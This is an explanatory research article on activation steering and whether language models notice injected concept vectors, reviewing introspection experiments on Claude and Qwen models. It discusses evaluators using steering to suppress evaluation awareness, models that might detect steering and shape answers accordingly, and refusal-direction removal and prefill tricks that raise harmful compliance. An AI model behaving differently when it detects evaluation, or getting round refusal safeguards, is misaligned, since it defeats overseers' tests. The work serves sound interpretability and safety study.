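# Whether language models notice injected activations as they notice prompts

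## Prompting, steering and the proposed line between them

Activation steering changes what a large language model writes by adding a vector (a long list of numbers) to the model's internal state while it runs. Prompting changes the output by changing the text the model receives. Either method can change the model's topic, tone or willingness to answer. A model can quote an instruction in its prompt, reason about it or refuse it. A steering vector leaves the text unchanged, so it has seemed natural to assume that a model cannot notice one. Since 2025, several groups have tested this assumption by adding vectors and checking whether the model reports them. Here, a model "notices" an intervention if what it writes, or how likely it is to write it, depends on the intervention in the right way, which implies nothing about experience.

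### From text to activations

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, first replaces each token with an embedding, a vector the model learned for that token in training. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 96 of them in GPT-3. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this process as a running sum, in which each layer computes something from the current vector and adds the result to it. The running vector at each token position is called the residual stream. After any layer, it equals the original embedding plus everything the layers so far have added. After the last layer, the model turns the final vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one token, appends it to the text and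 repeats the process.

The residual stream does no computing of its own and does not mark the source of what is written to it. Elhage and colleagues think of it as a channel through which the layers communicate, and they point out that whatever a layer writes there persists unless a later layer deletes it.

Most of the work inside a layer concerns one position at a time. Attention is the exception, since it moves information between positions. For every token an attention head computes a query, a key and a value from the residual stream. It compares the present token's query with the keys of earlier tokens, and the better the match, the more of the earlier token's value it copies over. If hᵢ is the residual stream at position i, one head changes it to

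hᵢ + Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ M hⱼ

where Aᵢⱼ is the weight that position i gives to position j, and M is a matrix learned in training. So a later token has no access to the earlier words as such. It has access to vectors computed from the residual streams at their positions, layer by layer.

Software normally stores the keys and values of past tokens in a KV cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them for each new token. In *Latent introspection and other open source introspection*, a post about their own experiments, vgel, Vaněk and colleagues stress that the cache is in effect a hidden state that lasts through a conversation and can carry a concept that never appears in the text. Recomputing the cache instead of keeping it makes no difference to the model, as long as the recomputation includes the vector again for any steered passage.

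### Where a steering vector enters

Suppose a user asks a model how to spend ten dollars, and somebody wants the answer to be about bread. One way is to put an instruction ahead of the question: "Whatever the user asks, talk about bread." The model reads it and recommends a good sourdough loaf. The other way leaves the user's question as the only text. While the model processes that question, the software changes the residual stream at some layer:

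h′ = h + αv

Here h is the residual stream as the model computed it, v is a steering vector for bread, and α is the injection strength. The model may well recommend the same loaf. Anthropic publicly demonstrated much the same thing with *Golden Gate Claude* (2024). It turned up an internal feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in its model Claude 3 Sonnet, and when asked how to spend $10, the model would recommend driving across the bridge and paying the toll.

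The vector itself usually comes from text. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, ran a model on two contrasting phrases and subtracted one set of activations from the other. One of their pairs was "Love" and "Hate", another was a sentence about talking constantly about weddings and the same sentence with a "not" in it. For bread, a recipe that Jack Lindsey of Anthropic used is easy to follow. Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, gave the model the request "Tell me about bread", recorded the residual stream at the last token before the reply, and did the same for 100 other words. Then

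v = h(bread) − average of h(other words)

The subtraction removes what all such requests have in common and leaves roughly what is specific to bread. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind vgel's post, contrasted "Please talk about bread." with "Please talk about anything." across many openings of the reply and took the main direction along which the two differed. None of these methods guarantees that the vector represents bread and nothing else, and Lindsey lists this among the limitations of his work.

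Injection strengths cannot be compared directly across papers, because the vectors being scaled differ in length. Lindsey got his best results at strengths of 2 and 4, while Pearson-Vogel and colleagues used 20. Within a single set-up, too low a strength has no effect and too high a strength makes the model incoherent.

Experimenters also choose where to add the vector and for how long, which determines what the model could notice. Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, add it at one layer and one position, the last token of the prompt. Lindsey, in his main experiment, adds it at every token from just before the question to the end of the reply. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues add it only while the model processes an earlier turn of the conversation, and remove it before asking anything.

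With the instruction, the word "bread" has its own position in the context. Its embedding enters at the first layer, and every layer computes keys and values at that position, so a later token can retrieve the exact wording, where it stands and the turn it belongs to. With the vector, no position holds the word. When Fonseca Rivera and Africa steer Qwen 2.5 32B, for example, they inject a vector at layer 43 of 64. Up to the point of injection, the keys and values are unchanged. Above it, the keys and values at the steered position come from an altered stream, and a later token that attends there can pick up some information about bread, but without a sentence or speaker attached. This difference lasts only until the model writes "loaf", because bread is then in the text and every layer can read it like any other word.

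Prompting resembles steering in that an instruction also takes effect only by changing activations at later tokens. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) therefore treats prompting as a kind of activation steering whose effect varies from token to token. Soft prompts, which are trained vectors that replace word embeddings at the input and correspond to no actual text, fall somewhere between the two. However, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that, under certain assumptions, almost no steered state could have come from a prompt.

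### The line, and who relies on it

The proposed distinction is that a prompt is content the model can attend to, reason about and resist, while an injected activation changes the state in which the model attends and reasons, without appearing as content.

Fonseca Rivera and Africa write that the use of steering rests on a "common (and rarely stated)" assumption that "the model cannot tell that its activations were modified". They are referring to steering used to bring out latent behaviours, to adjust style and persona, and increasingly to run safety evaluations, and they cite Rimsky and colleagues (2024), Chen and colleagues (2025) and Hua and colleagues (2025) as examples. They attribute the assumption to the practice and do not point to a statement of it in any of the three papers. In their post on the paper, they write slightly more cautiously that evaluations that use steering "often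 assume" that the model cannot tell.

Evaluators have a reason to want steering to go unnoticed. Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, which is known as evaluation awareness, and may then behave better than they otherwise would. Hua and colleagues use steering to suppress that recognition, and Pearson-Vogel and colleagues call steering a commonly proposed defence against it. Telling the model in the prompt that the conversation is real would give it another piece of evidence to weigh, possibly a suspicious one, whereas a steering vector is supposed to work without adding any evidence. Fonseca Rivera and Africa argue that a model that can detect steering could make its answers depend on whether it is being steered, and the evaluator would then misread the result.

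Other authors contrast prompting with steering without going this far. Anthropic described its bridge demonstration as a surgical change to the model's internal activations, not verbal play-acting or an added "system prompt" (standing instructions placed before the conversation). That describes the mechanism but doesn't address whether the model could notice the change. Turner and colleagues turned to vectors because prompting has limited reliability, and because they suspected that vectors could draw out a wider range of abilities. Wu (2025), in *On representation steering*, comes closer to the part of the line about resistance. He observes that jailbreaks, prompts written to get round a model's restrictions, can override an instruction to avoid some topic, whereas one trained steering method withstood the jailbreaks that defeated the prompts. But those jailbreaks were text supplied by someone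 else, so the result doesn't show whether the model could counteract the vector unprompted.

A decent argument for the line is that, as Lindsey notes, models never encounter concept injection (steering with a vector for a known concept, to see whether the model reports it) during training. Training therefore never rewarded a model for detecting an injection, and any mechanism that does so must have developed for some other purpose. The argument against the line is based on the architecture. Fonseca Rivera and Africa write that the effect of an injection propagates to all downstream activations and could in principle be used anywhere later in the computation. Later layers therefore receive the vector's effect even though it isn't in the text. The dispute is over whether anything in those layers treats the injected concept as an anomaly, or whether they simply process it like any other concept.

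### Four questions in place of one

"Can the model tell?" runs together several abilities that a model may have separately. The table sets them out for the ten-dollar question.

| Question | Asked of the instruction | Asked of the vector |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Does the model report that something in the prompt is pushing its answer? | Does it report an intervention, and report none when there was none? |
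| Identification | Can it name bread as the topic? | Can it name bread when the word occurs nowhere? |
| Source attribution | Can it say that the push came from the text, and from whose turn? | Can it say that the push came from a change to its activations, and not from something it read? |
| Resistance | Can it answer as it would have done without the instruction? | Can it answer as it would have done without the vector? |

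A model that always answers "yes" would catch every injection, so a detection rate means little without the false positive rate, which is how often the model reports an injection on trials where there was none.

Text does not automatically pass all four either. A model that obeys the bread instruction has read it and not resisted it, as is normal with prompting. To learn whether the model could resist, an experimenter has to give it a reason to. A model can also misattribute the source of text. In a prefill, someone writes words into the model's turn as though the model had produced them, and the model may or may not recognise that it didn't write them.

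Experiments with steering vectors already show that noticing steering is separate from resisting it. Fonseca Rivera and Africa define steering awareness to include detecting and identifying the steering. They trained models to do both and found them no better at resisting it.

### When a report counts as introspection

A model can say "I notice a thought about bread" for reasons other than noticing one, so the cause of the report matters. Lindsey sets four criteria for what he calls introspective awareness.

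1. Accuracy. The description has to be true. Models fail this when they claim knowledge that they lack, and a model that reports a bread injection on an untouched trial fails it too.
2. Grounding. The description has to depend causally on the state it describes. A model that calls itself a transformer-based language model is right, but it may only be repeating what it learned in training. Injection offers a direct test: replace the bread vector with one for aquariums, and the report should change to aquariums.
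3. Internality. The causal path from state to description must not run through the model's own earlier output. Lindsey's example is a model steered to obsess over a concept, which recognises the obsession after a few sentences.
4. Metacognitive representation. The model has to register the fact about its state before or while it puts it into words. Suppose an experimenter asks what a model is thinking about and stimulates neurons that push it towards the word "love". It starts with "I am thinking about", as anyone would, and the push then supplies "love". The sentence is accurate and grounded, yet nothing in the model need have recognised anything until the word was out.

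The third criterion, internality, bears most directly on the line between prompting and steering. The steered model might write three sentences that all end up in a bakery, then add, "I seem to keep coming back to bread." This remark is true, and it is grounded, since a vector for cats would have led to three sentences about cats and a remark about cats. It fails on internality because any other reader could have drawn the same conclusion from the three sentences alone. The model has shown that it can read its own text, but not that it has access to the injected state itself. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues, 2026) reports what may be a case of this kind, in which steered models break off with phrases such as "wait, that's not right" and return to the subject while the vector is still active.

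Comșa and Shanahan, whose definition Lindsey discusses, would draw the boundary elsewhere. They require only an accurate report with a causal link to the internal state, so the bakery remark would meet their definition. Song and colleagues reply that this definition admits inferences that an outside reader could make equally well, and Lindsey agrees with them. Their objection seems right for the study of introspection. The distinction is less useful to an evaluator who needs steering to go unnoticed, because a model that infers the steering from its own odd sentences has still detected it.

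The experiments are designed to stop the model from inferring an injection from its own output. Lindsey counts a trial as a success only if the model affirms an injected thought before or as it names the concept. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues go further. They fix the wording of the steered turn in advance, remove the vector, and then measure only the probability that the next token is "yes", so the model has no odd output to learn from.

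The fourth criterion is harder to establish, and Lindsey says he does not demonstrate it directly. He instead relies on how the question is phrased. A model injected with the bread vector can answer "bread" when asked what it is thinking about, simply because the vector makes that word more likely. When asked whether it detects an injected thought, it has to say "yes" first, and a tendency to say "bread" does not by itself produce a "yes".

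## Theory: how far an injected state differs from a prompted one

A model can tell an injected concept from one it has read about only if the two produce different activations. Mishra and colleagues proved that almost no steered state could have come from a prompt. Their proof concerns only exact equality, so a steered state could still be very close to a prompted one.

### Steered states that no text produces

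A model has a finite vocabulary and a finite context window, so there are only finitely many prompts, and each produces exactly one state at a given layer and position. The residual stream can take values anywhere in a continuous space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. The states that prompts can produce are isolated points in this space, so adding a randomly chosen vector to one of them will almost certainly give a state that no prompt can produce.

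Real steering vectors aren't random, though. They come from the model's own states on real prompts, so they could conceivably lead from one reachable point to another. In the extreme case, an experimenter takes a single prompt on each side of the contrast, subtracts, and adds the difference back to the second prompt's state. That simply gives the first prompt's state. To show that ordinary vectors don't do this, Mishra and colleagues define

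g(Θ) = ‖r′ − (r + v)‖²

where Θ is the full set of weights, r is the state of the steered prompt just before the addition, v is the steering vector, and r′ is the unsteered state of any other prompt. All three vectors depend on Θ. If g is zero, the other prompt reproduces the steered state exactly. The proof then goes as follows.

1. If the network uses smooth activation functions such as GELU, g is a real-analytic function of the weights, which means that near any point it equals its own Taylor series.
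2. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of no volume. One example of weights with g > 0 therefore settles the matter.
3. Mishra and colleagues build such examples by hand. In one, they switch off all the layers, so that every state is just an embedding. In another, a single attention head looks up the first word on which the two prompts differ.
4. Weights drawn at random then avoid a collision with probability one. Training for a finite number of steps preserves this, according to an earlier result by Nikolaou and colleagues (2025), who used the same technique to prove that two different prompts almost surely never share a state.

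"Almost surely" refers to the random draw of the initial weights. The proof also covers an adversary who picks a vector to force a collision at one token. The two states then almost surely differ again at the next token.

For vectors made by subtracting averages, the proof requires at least two prompts on each side of the contrast, some difference in their lengths, and no position at which all the prompts on one side have the same token. Lindsey's recipe for the bread vector doesn't meet all of these conditions, because it has only one prompt on the positive side and all the others start with "Tell me about", though Mishra and colleagues consider the conditions true of all practical sets of prompts. The conclusion probably holds for the bread vector too, since the proof needs only one suitable example of weights and a different example might work, but the published argument doesn't cover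 the vectors that matter most for introspection experiments.

Mishra and colleagues also searched for prompts that would reproduce steered states in three small models, Llama 3.2 1B, Qwen 2.5 0.5B and Gemma 3 1B. For ten harmful requests, they removed the direction behind refusals, and for ten other questions they added a vector for an "evil" persona. They then ran SipIt, an algorithm by Nikolaou and colleagues that tries every token in the vocabulary at the first position until one reproduces the observed state, fixes that token and moves on to the next position. SipIt recovered the original prompts from unsteered states but failed at the first token on steered states, for every model and prompt.

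When forced to accept the nearest token anyway, the algorithm mostly returned the original prompt, and running that prompt gave the ordinary, unsteered answer. So the steered state was closer to the state for the model's actual text than to the state for any other text of that length. For example, when a model reads a request for hacking software, removing the refusal direction doesn't turn its state into the one a more innocent request would produce.

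SipIt only covers prompts of the original length, so Mishra and colleagues also tried putting up to 64 examples of answered harmful requests in front of the question. With 32 or more examples, Llama often stopped refusing, but its activations moved further from the steered ones. Even when they had the model copy a steered answer word for word, its activations at those words did not match the steered ones.

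### Unreachable and unnoticed

None of this shows that a model would notice an injected state, because the theorem applies equally to a steering vector a billionth of the usual length, which nobody expects a model to detect. Mishra and colleagues leave open how close a steered state can come to a prompted one. They also treat activations as real numbers, but computers round them, so a steered state could in principle match a prompted one exactly. In their tests, a version of Llama with its weights rounded to four bits gave much the same results.

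The theorem is also about internal states, and text can sometimes lead to the same behaviour as steering even though the states differ. Mishra and colleagues sometimes say that no prompt produces the steered behaviour, but they don't prove this. In their own tests, forcing Llama 3 8B to begin its reply with the word "Here" raised its rate of answering harmful requests from 3.8% to 92.8%, compared with 99% under steering. In a version trained to withstand attacks on its internal states, however, the rate was 0% with "Here" and 91% with steering.

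An experiment with random noise shows that putting a model in a state no prompt can produce isn't enough to make it report anything. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues replaced their concept vectors with random vectors of the same length at each layer. By the theorem, these too almost surely put the model in such a state. Averaged over 16 wordings of the prompt, nine concepts and ten random draws, the noise raised the probability of a "yes" by 0.24 percentage points, compared with 21.1 for the concept vectors.

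### A prompt is an addition too

Steering and prompting have more in common than the theorem separating their states suggests. *Towards a Unified View of Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning* (He, Ma and colleagues, 2021) derives how a prefix changes attention in prefix tuning, which adapts a model by training only a set of vectors placed in front of the keys and values at every layer. The same algebra applies when the prefix consists of ordinary words.

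Take one attention head at one position, with query q. Before normalisation, a token with key k gets the weight exp(q·k). Let Z_P be the sum of these weights over the prefix and Z_T the sum over the rest of the text. The head's output is the weighted sum of all the values, divided by Z_P + Z_T. If we group the terms by where they come from, this becomes

output = (1 − λ) o_T + λ o_P, with λ = Z_P / (Z_P + Z_T)

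where o_T is what the head would have returned without the prefix, and o_P is what it would return from the prefix alone. Rearranging gives

output = o_T + λ (o_P − o_T)

which is the original output plus a vector. Suppose that the prefix is the instruction to talk about bread. At a word where the head's weights add up to 1 for the instruction and 3 for the question, λ is 0.25, and the head moves a quarter of the way towards whatever it reads from the instruction. At a word where they add up to 1 and 19, it moves a twentieth of the way. With a prefix of only one token, o_P is that token's value whatever the query is, so the prefix contributes a fixed vector and only its weight varies. That is close to steering.

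The instruction's effect differs from steering because λ depends on the query. The head can give the instruction a lot of weight when the model is about to name a purchase and almost none in the middle of a word. The instruction also competes with the rest of the text for attention. In the version of the formula in *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025), prefix and input share one denominator, so the prefix loses whatever attention the input gains. By contrast, the software adds the steering vector αv in full, however long the conversation is and however irrelevant bread is to the current word.

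The formula is exact for a single head with given inputs. Over many layers the effects compound, because the instruction also changes the states of the other words, and therefore the keys and values that later layers compute from them. One can still measure the total effect. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Geert Heyman and Frederik Vandeputte let a model answer with an instruction in its prompt, feed it the same answer without the instruction, and subtract the second set of activations from the first, token by token. By construction, the differences are the vectors one would have to add to get the effect of the instruction.

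### Steering that imitates prompts

Ordinary steering would reproduce these differences only if they all pointed in the same direction and had the same length at every token. Heyman and Vandeputte find a single direction plausible for many traits, but the lengths clearly vary. For example, an instruction that makes Llama 3.2 3B sycophantic shifts the activations strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others.

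They therefore let the strength depend on the state itself:

h′ = h + α · max(0, w·h + b) · z

Here z is the steering direction, and w and b determine how strongly it is applied at each token. Training adjusts all three to make the steered activations match those the instruction produced, using only answers in which the instruction worked. Training is done either at one layer or at all layers together. The table gives the average score for three traits (evil, sycophancy and hallucination), with each steering method set so that its text is as coherent as the prompted text.

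| Method in *Steer Like the LLM* | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |
| Difference of averages, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| Constant strength trained to imitate, all layers | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| Token-by-token strength trained to imitate, all layers | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |

The imitations match or beat the prompts they learned from in most of these comparisons. Much of the gain seems to come from imitating the prompt at all layers, because a constant steering strength then works nearly as well as one that varies by token. On AxBench, a benchmark for steering towards specific concepts, the token-by-token method scored 0.871 with Gemma 2 2B, compared with 0.731 for prompting. With the 9B model, the scores were 1.120 and 1.075. In 2025, *On representation steering* still reported that steering did worse than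 prompting on AxBench.

Formatting instructions were harder to imitate. Gemma 2 9B followed 71.9% of them with the best imitation and 85.7% with the prompt. For several kinds of instruction, training hardly brought the activations closer, which suggests that a single direction can't capture what those prompts do. The method also handles only one instruction at a time, not a whole system prompt.

Heyman and Vandeputte also measured how closely the imitation matched the prompted activations. They divided its error by the size of the shift that the instruction causes, so a value of 1 is as far off as no steering. For sycophancy in Llama 3.2 3B, the error of ordinary one-layer steering is above 1 at the layer where the vector is added, which means that steering initially makes the state less like the prompted one. The error drops below 1 in later layers. The trained imitation was much closer,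 and from layer 10 onwards it matched the prompted activations better than paraphrases of the instruction did.

So a state that no prompt produces can still be closer to a prompted state than the state from a paraphrase of that prompt is. Averaging may explain part of this, because the method learns from five instructions at once, and the middle of a group is usually closer to each member than the members are to one another. Even so, the non-surjectivity theorem does not imply that steered states are far from prompted ones, since the distance depends on how one steers.

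This matters for detection experiments, which mostly use constant vectors. A model that reports a constant vector might be reacting to its full strength at every token, which no instruction would produce. An injection that imitates a prompt would lack that clue. Heyman and Vandeputte score traits, obedience and coherence but not detection, so it remains open whether models notice their version less than a constant vector.

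### Soft prompts

To make a soft prompt, an experimenter starts with a set of random vectors and puts them where the embeddings of a system prompt would go. The model's weights stay frozen. The experimenter then runs the model on examples of inputs x and desired outputs y, and adjusts the vectors z by gradient descent to reduce

L(z) = average of −log p(y | x, z)

until they make the desired outputs as likely as possible.

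Soft prompts fall between prompting and steering, because they are trained vectors that contain no text, but later tokens can attend to them as they would to words. Mishra and colleagues' proof relies on the number of prompts being finite, so it doesn't cover soft prompts, which can vary continuously. In what they call preliminary experiments, they tried to reproduce steered answers with soft prompts of up to 15 vectors and failed.

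Khashabi and colleagues showed in 2021 that replacing each vector with the nearest word in the vocabulary is a poor way to read a soft prompt, a problem they called prompt waywardness. Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill (2026), summarising the problem in *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts*, say the nearest words are often uninformative and sometimes contradict what the soft prompt makes the model do. *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts* (2025) describes the nearest words as gibberish and reports that using them as a prompt loses the whole gain in performance. Because the vocabulary is sparse in such a large embedding space, even the nearest word is usually far from the vector. The model has also never seen the points between words during training.

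The model may still have access to a soft prompt's content even though the nearest words are useless. Several groups have tested whether it can put a soft prompt into words. Ramati and colleagues (2024) copied the activations of a soft prompt into a second run of the same model, where they prompted it to describe a task. This sometimes works, but it is sensitive to the choice of layers, and with Llama 3.1 8B there are 1,024 combinations to try. Kongsomjit and colleagues repeated the test with soft prompts for sorting text into categories. The method recovered both labels on a task with the labels "positive" and "negative", but it recovered none on their own much larger collection of tasks. They then trained a separate copy of the model as a translator, which recovered 80% of the labels. On more general tasks, its descriptions kept on average 32% of the soft prompt's performance when used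 as prompts. These results show that the soft prompt contains the information, but because the translator was trained to extract it, they don't show that the original model can use it.

Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) ran a more direct test in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*. They told Qwen 2.5 7B to love a certain animal, such as cats, and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then trained a soft prompt of 128 vectors on 10,000 of these sequences, none of which mentioned an animal, and asked the same model: "Reply with your system prompt in double quotes and nothing else." Some answers described an assistant with a profound love of cats. Others gave a stock phrase about being a helpful assistant or repeated the question.

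To get reliable answers, Hu and colleagues sampled up to 64 candidate sentences at a time over 12 rounds, and kept those that best predicted the number sequences when used as a prompt. The final texts named the right animal in 18 of 20 cases. This is an impressive way to find out what is in the data, but it doesn't show how often the model would have named the animal on its first attempt, because the search could discard bad answers. The method also worked, though less reliably, when steering rather than a prompt had given the first model its preference. A text can apparently capture some of a steering vector's effect on behaviour, even if it can't reproduce the injected state.

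In *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026), a model that handles images and text described pictures with a soft prompt in place, and the descriptions became a written prompt for detecting objects. The written prompt scored 12.5, but the same procedure without a soft prompt scored 12.2, so the result is weak evidence that the model had put the soft prompt into words.

All these tests measure whether the model can identify what its prompt contains, using a question that presupposes a prompt. The model is never asked whether the prompt is real text or something else, so we still don't know whether models can detect a soft prompt as such or attribute its influence to the right source.

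### When an injection is detectable in principle

Fonseca Rivera and Africa use a standard result from signal detection to work out how large a difference would have to be for something in the network to detect it. Suppose that, without an injection, the state for a text x is H = μ(x) + ε, where μ(x) is the expected state and ε is Gaussian variation with covariance matrix Σ. Σ describes how much the state varies in each direction, and they assume that it is the same for all texts. An injection adds αv to H.

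A detector can take a weighted sum of the entries of H − μ(x), with weights w. The injection shifts this sum by α wᵀv, while its ordinary variation has a standard deviation of √(wᵀΣw). The best choice is the one that makes the shift largest compared with the variation, and this turns out to be w = Σ⁻¹v. It gives large weights to directions in which the state normally varies little. Inserting it yields the signal-to-noise ratio

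SNR = α√(vᵀΣ⁻¹v)

which is the shift measured in standard deviations.

In a residual stream with only two dimensions and Σ = diag(4, 0.25), the state has a standard deviation of 2 along the first axis and 0.5 along the second, and Σ⁻¹ = diag(0.25, 4). The SNR is α√0.25 = 0.5α for a vector of length 1 along the first axis and α√4 = 2α for one along the second. The second vector is therefore four times as detectable as the first, even though they have the same length.

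At a 1% false positive rate, the detector catches about 3% of injections along the first axis and 37% along the second when α = 1. Detection rises steeply with strength, from about 9% at α = 0.5 to 95% at α = 2 along the second axis, so Fonseca Rivera and Africa predict a fairly sharp threshold. They also point out that the network could compute such a weighted sum during normal processing, and could learn it from training.

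This is a statement about the best possible detector for one known vector. A detector built for vector u that meets a different vector v gets a ratio of only

α uᵀΣ⁻¹v / √(uᵀΣ⁻¹u)

In the example, a detector for the first axis gives exactly zero for an injection along the second, although the second is easier to detect. This may help explain the noise experiment. Concept vectors come from differences between texts, so they probably lie in directions where ordinary text varies a lot. Random noise would mostly fall in directions where text varies less, so an ideal detector would find it more easily than a concept vector. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found the reverse, so their model can't have had an ideal detector for every direction. It seems instead to have detectors for certain meaningful directions. The detectors that Fonseca Rivera and Africa later trained also respond to some directions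 and miss others.

The Gaussian assumption is a simplification, but I think the more important one is hidden in μ(x).

A transformer's state is a fixed function of its input text, so a detector that could recompute μ(x) exactly would catch any injection, however small. Σ therefore measures the variation in the state that the detector fails to predict from the text. The later layers can't rerun the earlier ones, so they can at best estimate roughly what the state would have been without the injection.

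Whether source attribution is possible depends on how rough the detector's estimate of the expected state is. Suppose a detector uses one average state for all texts. When the user has asked about sourdough, the state shifts towards bread, and the detector responds just as it would to an injected bread vector. To tell the two cases apart, it has to take into account whether the context contains a word such as "sourdough". The unaltered keys and values below the injection layer hold that information, but the network needs a mechanism to compare it with the current state.

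## Experiments that ask a model whether a concept was injected

The most direct way to test whether a model has such a mechanism is to inject a concept and ask the model whether one was injected. In most of these experiments, models answer "yes" more often after an injection, but researchers disagree about why.

### Injected thoughts in Claude

Lindsey ran the test on nine Claude models, from Haiku 3 to Opus 4.1. In the prompt, he introduces himself as a researcher who can inject "thoughts" into the model's mind and says he will do so on half of the trials. He writes the model's reply, "Ok.", in advance. Then he asks: "Do you detect an injected thought? If so, what is the injected thought about?"

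He used 50 randomly chosen words, including "bread", "dust" and "xylophones", and ran 50 trials for each combination of model, layer and strength. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, graded the answers. A successful answer had to be coherent, claim to detect an injected thought before or as it named the concept, and name the right concept or a close relative. Trials in which the model detected the injection but misnamed the concept therefore counted as failures.

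Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at its best setting, with the vector added about two thirds of the way through the model at strength 2. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the production models (the versions released to customers) claimed to detect one. Because the samples are small, both rates are uncertain. Ten successes in 50 trials are compatible with a true rate between about 11% and 33%, and choosing the best of many settings tends to inflate the result. The true false positive rate could be as high as about 3%. Even so, the gap between 20% and zero is too large to be due to sampling error.

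The rate varied with the concept, and Opus 4.1 did best with abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal". When the vector entered in very late layers, the model sometimes mentioned the concept without reporting an injected thought, or reported one only after saying the word. In one example, the model correctly linked a vector for text in capital letters to loudness or shouting, and added that the thought was overly intense and stood out unnaturally. Lindsey regards only the detection and the rough identification as verified, and suspects the model may have made up the rest.

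The models that produced no false positives had all been through post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Some base models, which skip this stage, often claimed injections on trials without one, and none of them named injected concepts more often than it gave false positives. Variants of Claude trained to avoid refusals also had high false positive rates in some cases. The production models' lack of false positives could therefore come partly from a trained reluctance to claim unusual experiences, which would also keep them from reporting some injections they did detect.

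Random vectors had much less effect. Opus 4.1 reported no injection until they were as long as a concept vector at strength 8, and then it reported one on 9 of 100 trials. The gap between random and concept vectors is larger than a comparison of 9% with 20% suggests, because the 20% counts only trials where the model also named the concept correctly, and a random vector has no correct name. Reversed concept vectors, which also have no obvious meaning, worked about as well as ordinary ones at strength 4. For both random and reversed vectors, the model named things like "mirror", "water" and "Pennsylvania", with no pattern that Lindsey could see. He thinks the detection may be genuine in these cases even if the names are invented.

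He also considered two ways in which a model could say "yes" without detecting anything. First, an injected vector might make it say "yes" to any question. He therefore injected the same vectors while asking 20 questions whose answer is "no", such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment, and found no increase in "yes" answers. Second, the bread vector might make the model more likely to talk about bread, and claiming an injected thought would be the easiest way to do so. He therefore changed the question so that after a "no" the model had to talk about a concept of its choice. It could now talk about bread after either answer, yet it still detected the injection on 18% of 50 trials.

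### Asking after the vector is gone

Lindsey's experiment keeps injecting the vector while the model answers, but Pearson-Vogel and colleagues remove it before they ask the question. They inject it into layers 21 to 42 of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model with 64 layers, while the model processes a first message explaining the experiment and a fixed reply. Then they ask whether it detects an injected thought in its previous message, start its answer with "The answer is", and measure the probability of "yes". Since the text is the same with or without the injection, the injection can affect the answer only through the keys and values stored from the earlier messages.

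Across nine concepts, with ten versions of each vector, injection raised the average probability of "yes" from 0.2% to 0.3%. Sampled answers would almost all have been "no", which would have suggested that the model noticed nothing. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues then added a document to the first message. It explains how a transformer's cache carries earlier internal states forward, tells the model that it is wrong to think it can't introspect, and includes the abstract of Lindsey's paper. With the document, injection raised the probability of "yes" from 0.8% to 39.9%.

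Because the document is part of the steered message, it lengthens the steered passage, which could leave more traces in the cache. To test for this, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues replaced the document with meaningless Latin filler of the same length. They measured accuracy as the average of the probability of "yes" after an injection and the probability of "no" without one, so 50% is chance. Accuracy was 50% with no document, 70% with the document on introspection, and at most 57% with the filler or any other text they tried, including an essay on the history of human introspection. In this model, the document's content seems to matter more than its length.

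Its effect doesn't carry over to every model, however. The table gives the accuracy when the prompt correctly describes the injection.

| Model | No document | Document on introspection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 50.1% | 69.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 55% | 88.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75.2% | 37.9% |

Llama detected injections fairly well without help. After reading the document that made the Qwen models more sensitive, it said "yes" on 97% of trials without an injection. Its accuracy of 37.9% implies that it said "yes" on only about 73% of trials with one, so the injection made a "yes" less likely.

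The wording of the question mattered as much as the document. In one version, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues falsely told the model that they had finetuned its weights towards some concept and asked whether it detected the finetuning. With the document, Qwen-32B scored 84% on this question, compared with 70% when the prompt described the intervention correctly. Without the document, both scores were close to chance. The researchers infer that the model can't tell what kind of intervention took place. This is evidence against source attribution but doesn't test it directly, because each prompt asserts one explanation and the model never has to choose between two. Still, if the model could tell that its activations had changed and its weights had not, it should have scored lower with the false description than with the true one.

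Qwen-32B did best overall when Pearson-Vogel and colleagues mentioned only an unspecified way of making a concept more salient, and asked whether some concept seemed particularly salient at that moment. Accuracy was 68% with no document and 84% with the Latin filler. They acknowledge that a "yes" here is weaker evidence of detection, since the model could say it just because bread is prominent in its state, without registering that anyone had put it there.

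Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also used the logit lens to find where in the network the "yes" arises. This technique converts the state after an intermediate layer into word probabilities as though it were the final state. Under injection, the probability of "yes" begins to rise around layer 48, several layers after the last one they steered. It comes close to 100% between layers 58 and 62, then drops sharply in the last two or three layers. They suggest three explanations for the drop but test none of them: post-training may have taught the model not to claim unusual abilities, text about language models may rarely contain such claims, or the question may be so unfamiliar that the model falls back on "no". Whichever is right, an evaluator who reads only the answers could underestimate how much information about the injection the model still carries.

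They also gave the model a numbered list of the nine concepts in random order and asked which had been injected. Since the injection is off when the model answers, and the answer is a digit, a tendency to say "truth" doesn't help unless the model connects it with the right number. They measured success in bits, from 0 for no identification to 3.17 for perfect identification. With the true description of the injection, the document raised the score from 0.61 to 1.05 bits. The best of all 24 combinations of wording and document reached 1.66 bits. Under that prompt, Qwen identified "programming" 99.9% of the time when it was injected, "death" 89% and "truth" 86%, but never cats or bread.

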